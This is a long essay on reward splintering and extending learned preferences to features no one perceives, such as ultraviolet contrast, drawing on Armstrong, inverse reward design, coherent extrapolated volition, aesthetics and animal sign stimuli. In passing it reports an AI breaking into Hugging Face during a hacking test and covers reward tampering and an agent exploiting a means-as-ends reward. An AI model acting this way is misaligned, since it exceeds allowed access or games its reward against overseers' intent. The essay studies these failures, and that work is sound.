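As long as the world contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, adding shape, texture and glow does no harm. Even the negative weight on red is harmless, because if the system detects only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and it gives the usual score of 1. Finer distinctions of colour can also be harmless. For example, if some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, colour still separates the two kinds perfectly.

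The reward becomes ambiguous if the metals vary freely outside training. Suppose a later batch contains 50 rubes, 10 of them with vanadium, and 50 bleggs, 5 of them with palladium. The red count is 50 and the palladium count is 45. The two rewards both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about 15 of the new objects, so the reward has splintered. The system can discover this by checking the training objects for metal, even though neither it nor the person had considered metal during training. Armstrong proposes such checks to detect that a system has gone off-distribution.

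The person might be able to settle this case by explaining what the rubes are for. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More human feedback can resolve the first kind, but the second requires some other way of choosing. A preference about carbon monoxide in a room is of the first kind, while a preference about how an ultraviolet pattern looks seems closer to the second.

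Armstrong later proposed a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is larger if r fits the training data and is simple. Writing m(r) for the best expected score that the system could achieve by maximising r, the measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

In the earlier lighting example, the weights (2, 1, 0) gave plans A and B scores of 8 and 6, and the weights (1, 1, 1) gave them 5 and 9. If the system trusts both sets of weights equally, choosing the best plan for each would give an average score of 8.5. But the system must choose one plan for both, and the better choice, plan B, averages 7.5. The measure is the difference, 1 point. It would be zero if the same plan scored highest under both sets of weights, because their disagreement would not affect the choice.

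### Why simplicity has to come in

Suppose one more object arrives, identical to the earlier rubes. Counting all red objects extends the old reward, but so does counting all red objects except the new one, because the old model did not contain it. By the definition so far, any addition to the world splinters any reward. Nelson Goodman made the same point about induction with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which have different implications for emeralds not examined by then.

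Armstrong therefore counts only *natural* extensions, which nearly match the old reward on the old cases and can be defined simply in the new features. Splintering means that at least two natural extensions differ substantially. He acknowledges that deciding what counts as simple, and how close the match must be, takes judgement, and he suggests treating both naturalness and splintering as matters of degree.

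What counts as simple depends on the list of features. In Armstrong's example, a new feature could record temperature either directly or as a distance from the standard level, and he thinks the choice matters a great deal. If a system represents ultraviolet contrast directly, it is simple to specify a preference that ignores the feature or favors more of it. If the system represents departures from the usual ultraviolet contrast, a preference for keeping the usual level is just as simple. Engineers who choose the features therefore partly determine how preferences are extended, perhaps without noticing.

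A simple extension can also be wrong. One commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though an exception for two particular objects looks much like the artificial exception for one red object. Facts about visitors and display cases justify exempting the two objects, but the features used for sorting don't include those facts.

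Extending a reward in two steps can give a single answer where extending it in one step does not. Suppose every object in training is either a red cube or a blue egg, and the reward counts red cubes, but colour and shape vary independently in the wider world. A system that represents only colour extends its reward to the wider world by counting red objects. When it later learns about shape, it has already given red eggs a point and blue cubes nothing, so the natural extension is still to count red objects. A system that moves to the wider world and learns about shape in the same step has two natural extensions, counting red objects and counting cubes. The two-step route gives one answer only because the first system extended its reward by colour before it could represent shape. Armstrong concludes that a system should compare each new model directly with the training model instead of relying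 on earlier extensions.

The same thing could happen with lighting. A company might sell a system without an ultraviolet camera, use it in many kinds of buildings, and add the camera later. The reward would already ignore ultraviolet contrast everywhere, so the update would seem to raise no new question, even though no one had decided that ultraviolet contrast didn't matter.

### New situations and new models

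Another commenter objected that Armstrong's account merges two different faults. In the first, a system goes off-distribution while its features and probabilities stay the same. For example, an image classifier that was trained on black cats and white dogs, and learned to tell them apart by colour, will fail on white cats. In the second, the system changes its own model, and the old reward no longer has a clear meaning. Engineers can prevent the first fault by improving the environment or detecting when it departs from training. For the second, the commenter suggested defining the reward only over features that no refinement will alter, such as the readings of physical sensors.

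Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since methods for dealing with one fault may work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for preventing faults, but agreed that the remedies afterwards, such as switching the system off, might be much the same. Armstrong said he was most interested in what a system could do for itself when it suspects a problem.

The lighting system doesn't fit either category well. It represents ultraviolet contrast from the start, so its model need not change, and the problem exists even for rooms like those in training. The mismatch is between its features and the judges'. Tying the reward to sensors would not resolve this, because someone would still have to decide whether to include the ultraviolet camera. De Blanc also rejects goals defined by sensor readings, arguing that people who build agents care about the changes the agents make in the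 world.

### Whether an unperceived feature has a human counterpart

Armstrong's formalism starts with a reward that refers to features of a model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what such features correspond to in the world or in another model. He argues that people mostly value *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe. For example, a person may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if no news will ever come. A false report of that happiness would not fulfill the wish.

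But these variables belong to the person's model, which may be wrong. Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do to help. A system that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

Ultraviolet contrast creates the reverse mismatch, since the feature exists in the world and in the system's model but may have no counterpart in a person's model. People have concepts of things they can't perceive, such as atoms and the happiness of strangers, and many have a concept of ultraviolet light, so the physical quantity can have a counterpart. It is harder to find one for the appeal of an ultraviolet pattern. That appeal might fall under a broader variable such as beauty, but beauty could mean the experience of the people in the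 room or how a pattern would strike any creature able to see it. The concept splinters because people learned it from cases that didn't separate these meanings.

An advanced system might also use categories for which people have no concept. Wentworth hopes this will be fairly rare, and suggests in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that most high-level human concepts are natural ones. Wentworth's short summary, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes an abstraction as the information from one part of the world that is relevant far away, and predicts that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but after a short time only its energy, volume and number of particles help predict its motion. Any mind that needed to make such predictions would have a reason to track those quantities.

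*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept can be translated between minds that model the same data differently. The variable representing the concept must make the parts of a system roughly independent once its value is known, and it must be recoverable from any one part. For example, if a factory sets a batch of lamps to the same warmth, any lamp reveals the setting, and someone who knows the setting learns nothing more about one lamp by examining another.

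The guarantee covers minds that model the same data, so it doesn't directly apply to a person and a system with an ultraviolet camera. The ultraviolet output of a batch of lamps might meet both conditions for the camera's readings, but a person without those readings has no data from which to form the concept. Critics of the broader hypothesis argue that current AI systems develop similar concepts largely because they learn from photographs, text and code that people produced. If so, their agreement on trees or dogs is weak evidence about features outside human perception. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents has too few worked examples and that the mathematics is too loosely connected to them.

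Even from a successful translation, people would learn only what the system is measuring. A physicist and the lighting system can measure ultraviolet contrast in exactly the same way without either having a reason to increase it.

### Armstrong's 2026 argument about generalisation

Armstrong returned to the subject under the name *value generalisation*, the extension of human values to situations new to both people and the AI system. *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) argues that most familiar failures of AI alignment are failures of value generalisation. When a system tampers with its reward signal, for example, the signal is no longer linked to the intended goal as it was in training. The claim is very broad, and Armstrong had warned about an earlier version that it is not necessarily a good sign when everything seems to fit a framework.

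He divides approaches into three classes. In *naive* generalisation, a system keeps applying the categories it learned in training, unchanged. For example, a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will keep using snow. In *guided* generalisation, people notice the errors and correct them. In *explicit* generalisation, the system can robustly extend concepts itself, much as people do, and human help is useful but not essential.

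Naive generalisation means keeping whatever weight training gave to ultraviolet contrast. Guided generalisation is of little use here, because the people giving guidance can't see the pattern. Explicit generalisation would ideally give the answer that a thoughtful person would reach. But thoughtful people might disagree, so the system would still need a way to choose between their answers, or a reason to leave the question open.

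Armstrong believes that current AI lacks strong generalisation, his term for the ability that explicit generalisation requires. People first notice that a situation is unusual in a way that matters, he argues, then choose the concepts that apply, and then weigh them. He thinks language models are good at the last step but unreliable at the first two. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a story in which humans are defined as upright creatures without natural clothing. One listener grabs a "fellow" by the neck and says that he is no human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. The model defended the fellow's humanity. It recognised the old story in which Diogenes answers a similar definition by producing a plucked chicken, but missed the possibility that the fellow might be a plucked chicken too. A single trick question is weak evidence, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading.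 He also has a stake in the claim, because he is seeking funding for a research organisation or company to develop value generalisation. His follow-up, *Value generalisation theory of change: putting it into practice*, adds that people generalise from far less data than language models do.

Armstrong accepts that models succeed on almost any benchmark, including those made of long tasks, but says that they can't carry this performance over to the real world. He concludes that they are not learning to generalise, and describes them as remixing vast amounts of training data in non-trivial ways. Solutions to previously unsolved problems would be harder to explain this way, because a model could not have copied them from its training data. One commenter agreed that language models generalise worse than people, but thought that people tend to overestimate the gap, since earlier kinds of AI would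 have had almost no ability to generalise.

Evidence from driving is mixed. Armstrong wrote that fully autonomous cars do not exist, mainly because their AI cannot generalise consistently to novel situations. Waymo runs a paid driverless taxi service in several cities, which counts against the claim that such cars do not exist. But its cars work only in limited areas, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck. Armstrong concedes that people on both sides of this argument can find strong support in the evidence.

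His narrower claim about values is easier to defend. Developers can check a proof or a test score, but Armstrong argues that no comparable test exists for whether a system has extended a value correctly. A system can also drop an empirical concept that stops being useful, but it should not drop "human" from its values just because it can predict the world without that concept. A commenter on his post mentioned a case where OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. This fits Armstrong's view that models often fail to detect when they should stop and request guidance, but training that rewarded finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour even in a model that did detect it.

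## Competing rules for valuing a feature no one perceives

The lighting system needs a weight, u, for ultraviolet contrast, but the judges' choices are consistent with any value of u. The system could ignore the feature, treat it cautiously, or work out its value from its effects. It could also estimate what someone who could see the pattern would prefer, or convert the pattern into a visible form and have people judge it. Armstrong went through a similar list in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) and said nobody really knew which approach would turn out better.

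Three plans show how the rules differ. Plan A has strengths of (3, 2, 0) for warmth, symmetry and ultraviolet contrast, and plan B has (2, 2, 5), as before. Plan C has (3.1, 2, 50), so it is slightly warmer than plan A and floods the room with ultraviolet light. With weights of 2 for warmth, 1 for symmetry and u for ultraviolet contrast, the plans score 8, 6 + 5u and 8.2 + 50u. The values of u in the table only illustrate what each rule might produce.

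| Rule | u | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Assume the worst weight between −1 and 1 | −1 | 8 | 1 | −41.8 |
| Count its effects | −0.2 | 8 | 5 | −1.8 |
| Ask an idealised perceiver | 0.6 | 8 | 9 | 38.2 |
| Show it as a violet glow and ask people | 0.6 | 8 | 9 | 38.2 |
| Show it as grey speckle and ask people | 0.1 | 8 | 6.5 | 13.2 |

Plan C gets enormous scores under the positive weights because a linear score keeps rising with contrast, however high the contrast gets. Someone who enjoys a contrast of 5 might find 50 unbearable, so a weight based on rooms like plan B is unreliable for plan C, whichever rule produced it.

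### Ignoring the feature

A nonzero weight cannot come from the judges' choices and would most likely come from the engineers' own taste. Zero is also the simplest natural extension of the old preferences if the system represents ultraviolet contrast directly. If no one will ever see the pattern, it is hard to name anyone who would be worse off when the system ignores it.

But a system that gives ultraviolet light a weight of zero will accept any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. Plan C beats plan A by 0.2 points because it is a little warmer, and its 50 units of ultraviolet contrast do not affect its score. If each unit does harm worth 0.2 points, plan C should score −1.8. Even a harm of 0.005 points per unit would make it worse than plan A.

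Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes makes this precise under one set of assumptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's claim is not obviously true of every objective, but is likely to hold if the system is maximising or minimising some of the variables in its objective. The lighting system maximises warmth, so the claim probably applies to it.

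A defender of zero can answer that people already care about plan C's harm. Burnt skin and faded curtains belong in the score anyway, and the system could ignore only how the pattern looks. I find no flaw in that answer, but it makes zero a rule about appearance alone, and someone still has to find all the harms. Limiting the search would also help, since plan C comes up only if the system may consider rooms with ten times the ultraviolet contrast of plan B.

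### Staying near the familiar, or assuming the worst

A more careful system would treat its ignorance as a risk. Armstrong proposed a *feature-preserving reward*, which adds to the ordinary score a term for how typical a situation is of the training data. One version is

R + α log Q

where R is the score learned in training, Q is the probability that the system's model gives to the situation, and α sets the strength of the term. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unusual situations lose points.

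Suppose 40% of the training rooms had plan A's level of ultraviolet contrast and 1% had plan B's. For that feature alone, the logarithms of these shares are about −0.9 and −4.6, so with α set to 1, plan A scores 7.1 and plan B scores 1.4. If the shares were reversed, plan A would score 3.4 and plan B 5.1, because the term favors whichever level was more common in the training rooms, whether or not that level was good.

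Armstrong thinks this version is almost certainly too restrictive to use. If time is one of the features, for instance, every moment after training is atypical. He suggests letting engineers name features that may vary freely. But they would then have to decide whether ultraviolet contrast belongs on that list, which is close to the question they started with.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start instead from the reward function that an engineer writes down. In their example, Alice writes one for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, over dirt where possible and grass where necessary. She never thinks of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into some. They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the surroundings she had in mind. The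 probability of a candidate set of true weights, w, is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward. φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature the robot would meet if it followed her reward in the training world, and w·φ̃ is the score of that behaviour under w. A larger β means the robot trusts Alice more as a designer. Z(w) is a correction that stops a candidate from looking probable just because it scores everything highly.

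The training world contains no lava, so candidate reward functions that differ only in their weight for lava explain Alice's reward equally well. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava's value as it was before. It samples many candidates, finds the lowest score any of them gives each route, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. In the simulations, this kept the robot away from lava far more reliably than following the written reward did.

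If u could be anything from −1 to 1, the lighting system would choose in the same way. Plan A scores 8 whatever u is, while plan B could score as low as 1 and plan C as low as −41.8, so plan A wins. This result depends heavily on the range assumed for u. If the engineers believed that ultraviolet contrast could only be neutral or good, the worst weight would be 0, and plan C would win.

The ultraviolet case also differs from the lava case because the rooms the judges walked through had ultraviolet contrast, whereas Alice's training world had no lava. Applied without changes, the method would infer that a designer who was content with those rooms didn't mind the ultraviolet light in them. To prevent this, the engineers have to tell the system that nobody could see the light.

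Worst-case planning has an odder weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in an appendix. Its choice of plan depends on where each feature's zero is set, which is usually arbitrary. Suppose the engineers record ultraviolet contrast as a departure from a usual level of 5. Plan A's contrast is now −5 and plan B's is 0. The worst weight for plan A becomes 1, which lowers its score to 3, while plan B scores 6 under every weight. The rooms and the range of weights have not changed, but the system now picks plan B instead of plan A.

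The remedy is to compare each score with the score of a reference point. If the reference is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average of the training world instead makes the robot try to reproduce what was normal there. This worked best in their preliminary comparison, perhaps because the test worlds closely resembled the training world. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same family of choices and their general aim of avoiding actions whose reward varies a lot between plausible weights.

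The result also depends on whether the system assumes one worst weight for a whole plan or a separate one for each part. For example, a house might have one room with ultraviolet light 5 units above the usual level and another with it 5 units below. A single weight u gives 5u − 5u, which is always zero, so the house looks safe. If the system can assume a different worst weight in each room, it subtracts 5 points twice. The second method is harder to justify, since people presumably don't like ultraviolet light in one room and hate it in another, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it more robust because they had only a limited sample of weights.

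Caution can also rule out good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid both lava and "a giant pot of gold". It would avoid a wonderful ultraviolet pattern just as it would a terrible one.

Keeping things normal can even do harm. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep pain after operations at the usual level. It also gives the example of a robot that should leave a sushi roll on a conveyor belt for a waiting customer, but should lift a vase off a similar belt before it smashes. A formula that measures only distance from a baseline cannot distinguish the sushi from the vase, because the difference depends on what they mean to people.

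Holding a variable steady raises another problem, the main subject of *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. Suppose the system loses (v − 5)² points when ultraviolet contrast is v. It loses nothing in a room that stays at 5, but it loses 4 points in a room that alternates between 3 and 7, although the average there is also 5. Sunlight makes the contrast vary, so the system could lose fewer points by boarding up the windows.

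The usual reply is that caution is only a starting point. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* proposes that a system first learn what typically happens around it, then allow departures that turn out to be acceptable. That seems sensible for vases, since people notice when one breaks. But no one would notice a bad ultraviolet pattern, so the system would need one of the other rules to determine which departures are acceptable.

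### Working from effects

Sotala's answer to the N + 1 question starts from the idea that people form concepts largely as tools for getting things they value. When a new dimension appears, they can redraw an old concept to best serve those values. If the Flatlanders declared the rectangle forbidden because monsters inside it eat people, the right height for its walls depends on how high the monsters can reach.

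The same reasoning could have settled who owned the sky. Sotala guesses that the argument was roughly that an aeroplane flying high enough doesn't harm the landowner, that asking every owner for permission would make flying nearly impossible, and that nobody could have enforced a ban before radar.

American case law fits the guess quite well. Under an old legal maxim, ownership of land extended up to the heavens, so lawyers already had a rule for extending deeds to airspace. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the maxim because it would have exposed airlines to countless trespass suits. But the Court sided with the Causbys, whose farm lay under the approach to a military airfield. Bombers passed 83 feet overhead, and frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. The Court held that owners keep the space they can use in connection with their land, and that flights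 low and frequent enough to interfere directly with that use amount to taking property.

For the lighting system, suppose that each unit of ultraviolet contrast fades fabric and irritates skin enough to lower a plan's score by 0.2 points. Plan B then scores 5 and plan C −1.8, so plan A scores highest. As with carbon monoxide, the right facts and people's existing values are enough to decide.

A fixed weight of −0.2 would be a mistake, however, because ultraviolet light is harmful only through its effects. If the owner fits fade-proof curtains and no one's skin is exposed, the harm disappears and plan B should score 6 again, but a system that treated ultraviolet light as bad in itself would still avoid it.

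The agent in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* makes the same mistake when it stays at an intermediate step forever. Its learned reward for that step is only one twentieth of the reward for the goal, but it would receive the goal's reward once and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so staying at the step gives a higher average reward. Recalculating the light's effects for each room and keeping the shortcut out of the objective fixes this, but requires a good model of curtains, skin and everything else the light might touch.

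People don't keep means and ends apart very well either. Sotala gives the example of a child whose parents praise her for sharing toys, and who eventually wants to share even without praise. If ultraviolet light kept ruining curtains for a few generations, people might come to dislike it in itself, and the weight given to it would then reflect a real preference.

Facts about effects do not fully settle even the aircraft case. Some landowners presumably cared more about complete control of their property than about passengers' convenience, and the Court had to weigh the two. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues more generally that people revise their concepts when they meet sufficiently novel situations, in ways that depend on their values. A system trained only on factual questions could learn the pre-aircraft concept of ownership perfectly and still fail to predict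 how people would revise it once aircraft arrived.

Counting effects is easy to combine with the other rules, because it covers harms like plan C's but not how the pattern looks. Some philosophers would say that once the effects of a pattern nobody sees have been counted, there is nothing left to decide.

### Beauty that no one sees

Henry Sidgwick thought it would not be rational to produce beauty in nature unless people might contemplate it (*The Methods of Ethics*, 1874). G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one has ever seen or ever will. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore held that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that it would be rational to do something to bring it about.

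If Moore was right, u could differ from zero even if no creature will ever see the room. But readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, so they may be reacting to the pictures. Later in the same book, Moore judged the value of unseen beauty negligible next to that of the consciousness of beauty, and in *Ethics* (1912) he seems to have concluded that nothing is good in itself without some consciousness. His argument also depends on everyone agreeing about which world is ugly. Nobody has such an intuition about ultraviolet patterns, so even someone who accepted the argument would not know whether u was positive or negative.

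Sidgwick's view does not quite imply that u is zero. He spoke of *possible* contemplation, and an owner might one day buy goggles that show ultraviolet light. He also counted the pleasures of animals, and many birds can see ultraviolet light, so he would have had some reason to care about the ultraviolet pattern if a parrot were kept in the room.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined a Rembrandt painting next to a copy so good that a viewer cannot tell them apart by looking. He argued that the difference can still matter aesthetically to that viewer now, because knowing that the pictures differ gives the viewer reason to think that they might learn to see a difference, and changes how they look at the pictures in the meantime. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers from the 1930s fooled leading experts, but once people knew which paintings were his and could study them as a group,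 even laypeople could pick them out.

Goodman's argument works well for a lamp that hangs two millimetres off the axis, or for a faint regularity in the texture of a wall, because people might learn to perceive these with practice. It gives much less support to valuing ultraviolet contrast, because practice won't give the judges a new kind of receptor. Valuing that contrast requires imagining a viewer who can see it.

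### Asking an idealised perceiver

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses an example to explain the idea of acting on what a person would want if informed, rather than on what they said. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this to humanity as a whole. An advanced AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. The proposal was a sketch, and Yudkowsky noted almost at once that a new insight had made part of it outdated. In the later version in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the imagined people know everything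 the AI system knows, can consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. The system does what most of them would predictably want. The proposal is meant for someone already extremely confident that they can align an AI system with a complicated target.

Philosophers had developed a similar idea for a single person's good. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his condition would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton proposes that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want.

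An *idealised perceiver* of the rooms would be a version of the judge who could see ultraviolet light. Suppose this perceiver likes the pattern in plan B and gives the feature a weight of 0.6. Plan B then scores 9 and plan A scores 8. This is the only case so far where plan B wins without a change in what counts as usual.

Railton's wording casts doubt on that result, because his informed adviser chooses for the actual person, who will never see the pattern. An idealised perceiver choosing a room to live in might well take plan B, but with the same tastes might say that u is zero and recommend the warmer room to someone blind to ultraviolet light. The engineers have to decide which of these choices to ask about, and the second seems closer to acting on behalf of the people who will use the room.

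Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To be fully informed about the lives they might lead, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives can be appreciated only by someone with a particular character and history, and no one can have every such character and history. Someone who has already had every experience can't also know how each one feels to a person having it for the first time. The order in which the idealised person gains the experiences may also affect their judgement, and no order seems to be the right one. Even if these problems could be solved, the idealised person might be so strange that the actual person would have no reason to accept their judgement.

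The lighting case calls for a perceiver with only one extra sense, far less than the complete knowledge of every possible life that the view Rosati criticizes requires. The objection that such a perceiver is impossible therefore has less force here. The problem of order remains, because someone who has just gained ultraviolet vision might judge the same pattern differently from someone who has had it for ten years.

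It is also unclear how the extra sense should work. Ultraviolet light might look like a brighter violet or like a new colour, and the same judge could be given either version of the sense. Some people have gained a new perception, and their reactions are the closest thing to direct evidence of what a judge with an extra sense would say.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a difficulty about choosing beforehand. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is marvellous, but a human can't know what it is like without trying it. Becoming a vampire might also change what the person cares about most. So people can't decide by imagining the outcome and consulting their present preferences. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and its preferences are like.

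The first half of this argument concerns people who must rely on their own imagination. A system with good evidence about other people might correctly predict how the judge would respond, even though the judge could not. But prediction doesn't help with the second half. If the new sense changed the judge's tastes, so that warmth no longer mattered much, the system would have to choose between the old tastes and the new ones, and either choice would favour one version of the judge over the other.

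Asking many idealised people gives an answer only if enough of them agree. Arbital's example of something they might agree on is not wanting an AI system to turn them into paperclips, which is very different from a preference about decoration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that shared taste explains only about a tenth of how much people like abstract art, so there may well be no ultraviolet pattern that most of them want. In that case, coherent extrapolated volition would give no answer about u, and the system would need one of the other rules.

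*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* doubts that even actual people's wishes are close enough. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants a good hunt and the position of chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, could die out completely. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly oppose killing everyone, but give little or no guidance on subjects far from the conditions in which people evolved, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons, so many complete scorings are compatible with them. The essay still accepts extrapolation over a limited distance, as when people's taste for sugar conflicts with their wish to stay healthy. That case resembles Lonnie's because facts largely settle it, whereas valuing the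 look of an ultraviolet pattern requires extrapolating much further.

Armstrong is less troubled by the lack of a single right answer. On AXRP, he said human value has no true essence to discover, so there is no theoretical guarantee that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail. He cited the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as an extension that went well, although the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it. He also noted that an old concept can have more than one successor. The everyday idea of heat led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how warm things feel. If "beautiful" splits in the same way, it would be a mistake to ask which successor is the real one.

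### Translating the feature and asking people

Engineers could avoid relying on imaginary people by making the pattern visible to real ones. Robotics researchers have worked on the first step, finding out what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from people's demonstrations and checks how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. If people take care to keep the robot away from an obstacle, its distance from the obstacle will be similar every time. Features that people neglect vary more. The robot compares the variation with what it would expect for attended and neglected features, and infers which set of features the demonstrations left unsettled. It considers only features relevant to the task, since the number of possible sets doubles with each feature added.

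In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses this kind of detection to correct its estimate of what the person wants, so that it no longer treats neglect of a feature as a preference. It also uses detection to draw the person's attention to the neglected features before asking for comparisons.

Both ideas would help with a lamp that hangs slightly off centre, because a judge can look again. For ultraviolet contrast, detection would probably work if the levels varied freely from room to room. But if all the lamps came from one manufacturer, the levels would be similar, and it would look as though people had taken care over them. Drawing the judges' attention to the pattern would achieve nothing because they can't see it, so someone has to build a display that makes it visible.

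Suppose one display shows ultraviolet contrast as a violet glow. The judges like the glow, and their choices imply a weight of 0.6 for ultraviolet contrast, so plan B wins by 9 to 8. Another display shows the same measurements as grey speckle. The judges' choices then imply a weight of 0.1, so plan A wins by 8 to 6.5. Both displays are accurate, but the choice between them determines which plan wins.

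A good display should make equal steps in ultraviolet contrast look equal, without hiding the warmth and symmetry that the judges were already responding to. The glow and the speckle could both meet these conditions, so the engineers might try a dozen displays and see whether the judges' preferences stay the same. If the judges favoured plan B with nearly all of them, it would be harder to attribute the result to a fondness for violet.

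If the displays disagree, Armstrong's measure of splintering can show how much the disagreement matters. With equal trust in the glow and the speckle, the measure is 8.5 − 8, or half a point, which may be small enough to take plan A and move on. Even if people's preferences were stable across displays, they might react differently to the pattern itself, which would need to be tested by experiment.

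Translation is easier to justify when people need facts rather than an impression. A gauge that shows the carbon monoxide level as a number is a good translation, because nobody cares what the gas looks like. The same is true of a label with the warning that a lamp will fade the curtains in two years.

This approach also has a limit in the longer run. A display can show a room's one ultraviolet pattern, but an AI system might one day judge rooms by thousands of interacting features that no picture could show. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes the goal of a system that checks with people at first and then keeps extending its reward once they can no longer guide it.

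### Whether machine-made beauty has to suit people

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, considers the possibility that an AI system could develop forms of beauty too complex for people, to satisfy its own goals and preferences. The system might have to "dumb down" these forms to make them accessible, much as a chess program can play below its strength so that a person has a chance. People who approved of the simplified version would not have judged the original.

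Arielli also suggests that the public might learn to appreciate such work. Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music still has a small audience of mostly well-trained listeners, and others can find it unbearable. Untrained listeners' judgements would have given it a very low weight. Training would let people learn to appreciate complexity they can hear, as in Goodman's account of forgeries, but it would not let them hear ultrasound.

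Human taste may not be the right standard for valuing such a feature. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the alignment problem, as usually stated, covers aesthetic as well as moral values, because its goal is systems that share human values in general. But Helliwell concludes that full alignment would be undesirable for aesthetic values. Arielli similarly worries that a system that follows average preferences will tend to produce kitsch, such as sunsets and other safe, standardised pictures, while interesting art often breaks with what people expect.

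That is a reason to let machines experiment in settings meant for experimentation. A gallery, for example, could commission ultraviolet patterns and give visitors goggles to see them. The case is much weaker in a hospital ward, because plan B gives up two points on the qualities patients can see to add a pattern that is invisible to them.

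## Experiments with exaggerated and never-met stimuli in animals and people

Gallery visitors wearing ultraviolet goggles would see patterns they had never seen before. Their first reactions might be random, or they might favor some patterns because of how human eyes and tastes already work. Since the 1930s, biologists have tested how animals react to stimuli that are new to them but perceptible. Psychologists have done some similar work with people.

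### Responses that depend on a few features

Much of the early work came from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argues that an animal's innate responses depend on only a few features of what it encounters, which he calls *sign stimuli*. The animal may sense other features, but they don't affect the response.

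In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, defends a territory and develops a red belly. Tinbergen's team put model fish into more than 20 occupied territories. The owners attacked models with a red underside far more than models without one, even when the red models were crude shapes. Highly realistic models without the red had little or no effect. A male that had grown up alone and had never seen another stickleback responded to the same features. The ornithologist David Lack found a similar result in robins. Birds holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

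In effect, such an animal scores what it meets on a short list of features, as the lighting system's preference model does. Evolution or learning adjusted the scores using cases that occurred in nature, but an experimenter can present other cases.

### Gull chicks and the red rod

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one of them with the red patch painted yellow. As Tinbergen reports, two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Chicks also pecked at cherries and the red soles of rubber shoes.

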